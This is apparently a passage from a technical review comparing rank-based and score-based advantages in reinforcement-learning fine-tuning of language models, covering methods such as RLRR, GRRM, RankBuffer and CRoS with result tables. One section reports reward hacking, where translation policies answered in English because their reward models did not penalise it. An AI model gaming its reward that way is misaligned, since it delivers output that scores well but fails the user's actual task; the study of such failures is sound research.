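Choi and colleagues argue mainly that the order of the scores is more reliable than the gaps between them, which is closest to the classical invariance argument. They also mention outliers and stability. Their experiments test none of these three points, since they never distort the scores with a monotone transformation, add an extreme score or change the group size.

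### The missing control

A suitable experiment needs four training runs with the same prompts, learning rate and β:

| Advantages | Multiplier | Typical size |
|---|---|---|
| Z-scores | 1 | 1 |
| Z-scores | 1.31 | 1.31 |
| Ranks | 0.76 | 1 |
| Ranks | 1 | 1.31 |

Comparing runs with the same typical size removes the difference in the balance between reward and penalty. Comparing z-scores at both sizes, and ranks at both sizes, shows how much size matters by itself.

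Equal size doesn't guarantee equal drift, because ranks may push more consistently in one direction. The experimenter should therefore save checkpoints often, measure each one's KL divergence from the reference policy on the same held-out prompts, and have the judge compare checkpoints with equal KL. If the judge prefers the checkpoints trained with ranks, ranking gives better quality for the same drift. If the two tie, GOPO's advantage was speed, which a designer could also get from GRPO by lowering β or raising the learning rate. The experimenter should repeat each run with several training seeds, because many of the effects are only a few percentage points. They should also record answer lengths, because two policies can drift equally far in different directions and verbosity is one of the judge's five criteria.

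Part of this would need no new training. Anyone with the existing checkpoints could pair each GRPO checkpoint with an earlier GOPO checkpoint of the same KL and rerun the judge. The difference in penalty would remain, but the comparison would show whether the lead holds at equal KL.

### Ranks from an existing reward model

Niu and colleagues come closer to such a control with their method, Reinforcement Learning with Relative Rewards (RLRR). They trained Qwen3-1.7B on writing tasks with GRPO, using scores from two reward models, Skywork and URM. They then repeated the training with each reward model's scores converted to evenly spaced ranks between 0 and 1. Training on ranks raised the overall WritingBench score from 72.88 to 73.64 with Skywork and from 73.12 to 74.71 with URM, and it raised the score in each of the benchmark's six domains with both reward models.

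If these runs used GRPO's standard normalisation, both versions had advantages of the same typical size, so GOPO's main confounder is absent. This makes the result the best available evidence that ranking itself helps, though the evidence is thin. Niu and colleagues report neither the spread between training runs nor the KL divergence for these experiments, and the judge was a single critic model. The gain is also small compared with that from a better judge. Their Ranking Reward Model, which outputs only an order, reached 81.33, an improvement about four to ten times as large as the one from discarding the gaps between scores.

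Niu and colleagues argue for using ranks because reward-model scores can include outliers and their range is unstable. Standardising the scores already handles changes in range. Their writing experiment is consistent with the outlier argument but doesn't test it, because they don't show that extreme scores were common in the groups or that the gain came from the groups that had them.

For mathematics and logic, where a program can check the answer, RLRR has two versions. One uses ranks alone, with correct answers always above incorrect ones. The other adds a bounded correction to the program's score of 0 or 1:

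$$s_i = s_i^{\text{rule}} + 0.1 \, \tanh\!\left( \frac{G}{\mathrm{rank}_i} - 1 \right)$$

In a group of eight, the best answer gains 0.1, the fourth-best gains 0.076 and the last gains nothing. Niu and colleagues say the function strongly boosts top-ranked answers, but it barely separates them, since the second-best gains only 0.0005 less than the best.

The table shows average accuracy in percent for two models that DeepSeek distilled from its reasoning model R1. DAPO is a variant of GRPO that skips groups in which all answers get the same reward.

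| Model and task | GRPO | DAPO | Bounded correction | Ranks alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, mathematics | 53.4 | 54.0 | 55.4 | 55.5 |
| 1.5B, logic | 12.5 | 17.6 | 24.8 | 18.8 |
| 8B, mathematics | 62.9 | 64.2 | 65.9 | 64.1 |
| 8B, logic | 54.3 | 63.3 | 64.8 | 61.9 |

These gains are larger but are weaker evidence for ranking, because RLRR also used a reward model's evaluation of each answer, while GRPO and DAPO used only correctness here. The extra information matters most when all eight answers in a group are correct or all are wrong, because GRPO then makes no update. Late in training, fewer than 40% of groups still contained both correct and wrong answers. RLRR ranked the answers in every group, so every group contributed an update.

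The effect of group size supports this explanation. With eight answers per prompt, RLRR averaged 55.3% on mathematics and GRPO averaged 54.3%. With 16 answers, both averaged 55.4%, because larger groups are less often unanimous and GRPO wastes fewer of them. The control with random ordering also supports the explanation, since it achieved 1.2 of RLRR's 1.7 points of improvement with no information about quality beyond correctness.

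RLRR also keeps a correct answer's advantage from falling below −0.001, however low the answer ranks. When every answer in a group is correct, the update therefore reinforces roughly the upper half and practically ignores the rest, much as CMA-ES does when it moves its mean. GOPO penalizes the lower half as strongly as it reinforces the upper half, so RLRR's results on mathematics and logic don't transfer directly to GOPO.

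### Judges that compare

Yang and colleagues kept GRPO's z-scores but changed the reward model. Their Group Relative Reward Model (GRRM) writes a comparison of all the translations in a group, ranks them, and then gives each one a score that agrees with the ranking. GRPO standardises these scores as usual, so the z-scores still depend on the sizes of the gaps between them.

GRRM is a Qwen2.5-7B model trained in two stages. It was first trained to imitate comparisons that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote for about 18,800 Chinese-English examples, and then reinforcement learning rewarded it for the share of pairs it ordered correctly. On the test pairs with idioms and slang, it ranked the expert's translation higher 74% of the time, compared with 59% for the Bradley-Terry reward model.

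Yang and colleagues then used several reward models to train the same translation policy, also based on Qwen2.5-7B. The table shows how gpt-oss-120b, a separate language model, scored the resulting translations on standard test sets.

| Reward during training | Chinese to English | English to Chinese | English to seven other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (supervised model) | 85.5 | 76.8 | 65.7 |
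| Bradley-Terry model | 88.9 | 77.0 | 64.9 |
| Judge that scores one translation at a time | 89.0 | 45.5 | 8.2 |
| BLEURT, an automatic metric | 88.2 | 85.5 | 82.0 |
| GRRM | 89.9 | 87.9 | 83.9 |

The policies score similarly when the target language is English. The large gaps in the other columns come from reward hacking. Policies trained on the Bradley-Terry model or the one-at-a-time judge tended to answer in English when the task called for another language, and those reward models didn't penalise this. Ranking the same scores would not have helped, because an English answer with the highest score would also have had the highest rank. BLEURT also scores each translation separately, yet it came close to GRRM, so comparing translations isn't the only way to avoid this failure.

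Yang and colleagues are concerned that judges scoring translations one at a time often give several the same top score, which leaves GRPO with nothing to learn from. This motive isn't one of the classical three. They also concede that GRRM rewards the best candidate in a bad group. GRPO and GOPO do this with any reward model, since both score an answer only relative to its group.

*RankBuffer* (2026) replaces scores with ranks, but these ranks also come from a judge that compares answers. For each prompt, the method keeps an ordered list of earlier answers. The judge, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, places each new answer in this list, then ranks new answers that fall in the same gap against each other. The method turns the final order into evenly spaced rewards from −1 to 1 and adds a small reward for correct formatting before GRPO standardises the totals.

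After 200 steps with Qwen3-8B and groups of eight, this method beat five algorithms that trained on separate scores for each answer. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of open-ended requests, it scored 82.8, compared with 72.7 for GRPO and 74.2 for DAPO. On the harder Arena-Hard v2, it scored 30.2, compared with 27.5 for GRPO. Its lists began with four ready-made answers of known quality for each prompt, which the baselines didn't have. A version that filled its lists with the policy's own answers instead still scored 79.5 on AlpacaEval 2 and 28.4 on Arena-Hard v2.

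The same Qwen3 judge provided both the training rewards and the benchmark scores, so part of the gain may reflect the judge's preferences. *RankBuffer* argues for ranks because separate scores are hard to calibrate, vary in scale between prompts and often tie. The experiment doesn't test any of these claims in isolation, because no reported baseline sorts the separately assigned scores and trains on their ranks. The best of the other tested methods that build rewards from tournaments or pairwise contests performed about as well as *RankBuffer* but used more than twice as many judge tokens.

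### Ranking one reward among several

Scale becomes a bigger problem when a designer adds two rewards together. GRPO standardises only the total, so a reward with a much wider spread than the other dominates both the ranking of the responses and their advantages.

In *CRoS*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) try to reward models for actually using their written reasoning. They shuffle the lines of an answer's reasoning and measure how much this lowers the log-probability that a frozen copy of the model assigns to the final answer. A large drop suggests that the answer depended on the reasoning. Because the scale of the drop varies from question to question, they rank the correct answers in each group by it, map the ranks to evenly spaced values from −1 to 1, and add a multiple of each value to the answer's reward of 1 for correctness.

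On five logic and game datasets that the model had not trained on, training with this reward reached 46.8% accuracy, compared with 41.8% without the measure and 43.8% with the best of four rival measures of reasoning. On new problems of the kinds it had trained on, the model scored 34.5% at the default difficulty whether or not training used the measure. The reward adds a new signal as well as ranking, so these comparisons don't show how much of the gain, if any, came from ranking.

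Yu and colleagues' reason for ranking is a version of the classical argument about scale. GRPO's standardisation doesn't solve their scale problem because it happens after the measure has been added to the correctness reward. Their argument doesn't favour ranks over z-scores, because standardising the measure among the correct answers before adding it would also have given it a consistent scale. The measure also isn't a reward model's score, although a designer who adds such a score to a correctness reward faces the same problem.

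### Results that favour magnitudes

*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) argues the opposite, that the sizes of rewards hold information worth keeping. It objects to dividing by the standard deviation because this magnifies the differences between nearly tied rewards. In a diagnostic run with a 7B model, training without the division improved faster and reached a higher peak on both the training reward and a validation set. The paper doesn't treat this run as a main result, and the run didn't include ranks.

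The *RankBuffer* experiments suggest the reverse. Dr. GRPO, which also omits the division, scored 56.2 on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 72.7 for GRPO. Dr. GRPO also treats answer length differently from GRPO, so omitting the division may not be the cause. But the two results together make it unlikely that keeping magnitudes is always better or always worse. Which is better probably depends on whether small differences in a particular reward are real.

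In *HumorGen*, Ajayi and Mitra (2026) had a language model compare 24 jokes for each prompt, fitted Bradley-Terry ratings to the outcomes, and trained a 7B model offline with weights based on the ratings' z-scores. This training worked no better than ordinary fine-tuning on the top ten jokes. The result shows that comparative judgements don't guarantee a useful training signal, but it isn't evidence for or against using ranks.

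### A direct test of the outlier argument

*Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* (2026) reports the most direct test of a classical reason for ranking, though the test involves neither ranking nor training. The paper took 5,000 groups of 16 scored answers, shifted one reward at a time by four standard deviations, and recomputed the advantages. The other answers kept only 14.5% of the contrast between their advantages under GRPO's normalisation, compared with 52.9% under a method that limits how much any one answer can count.

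This result confirms that one extreme score can hide the differences among the other scores in a group. Ranks would have preserved nearly all of those differences, because moving one answer shifts each of the others by at most one place. But the outliers were artificial, and the test doesn't measure how often real reward models produce such scores or whether training a policy on the better-preserved advantages makes it write better answers.
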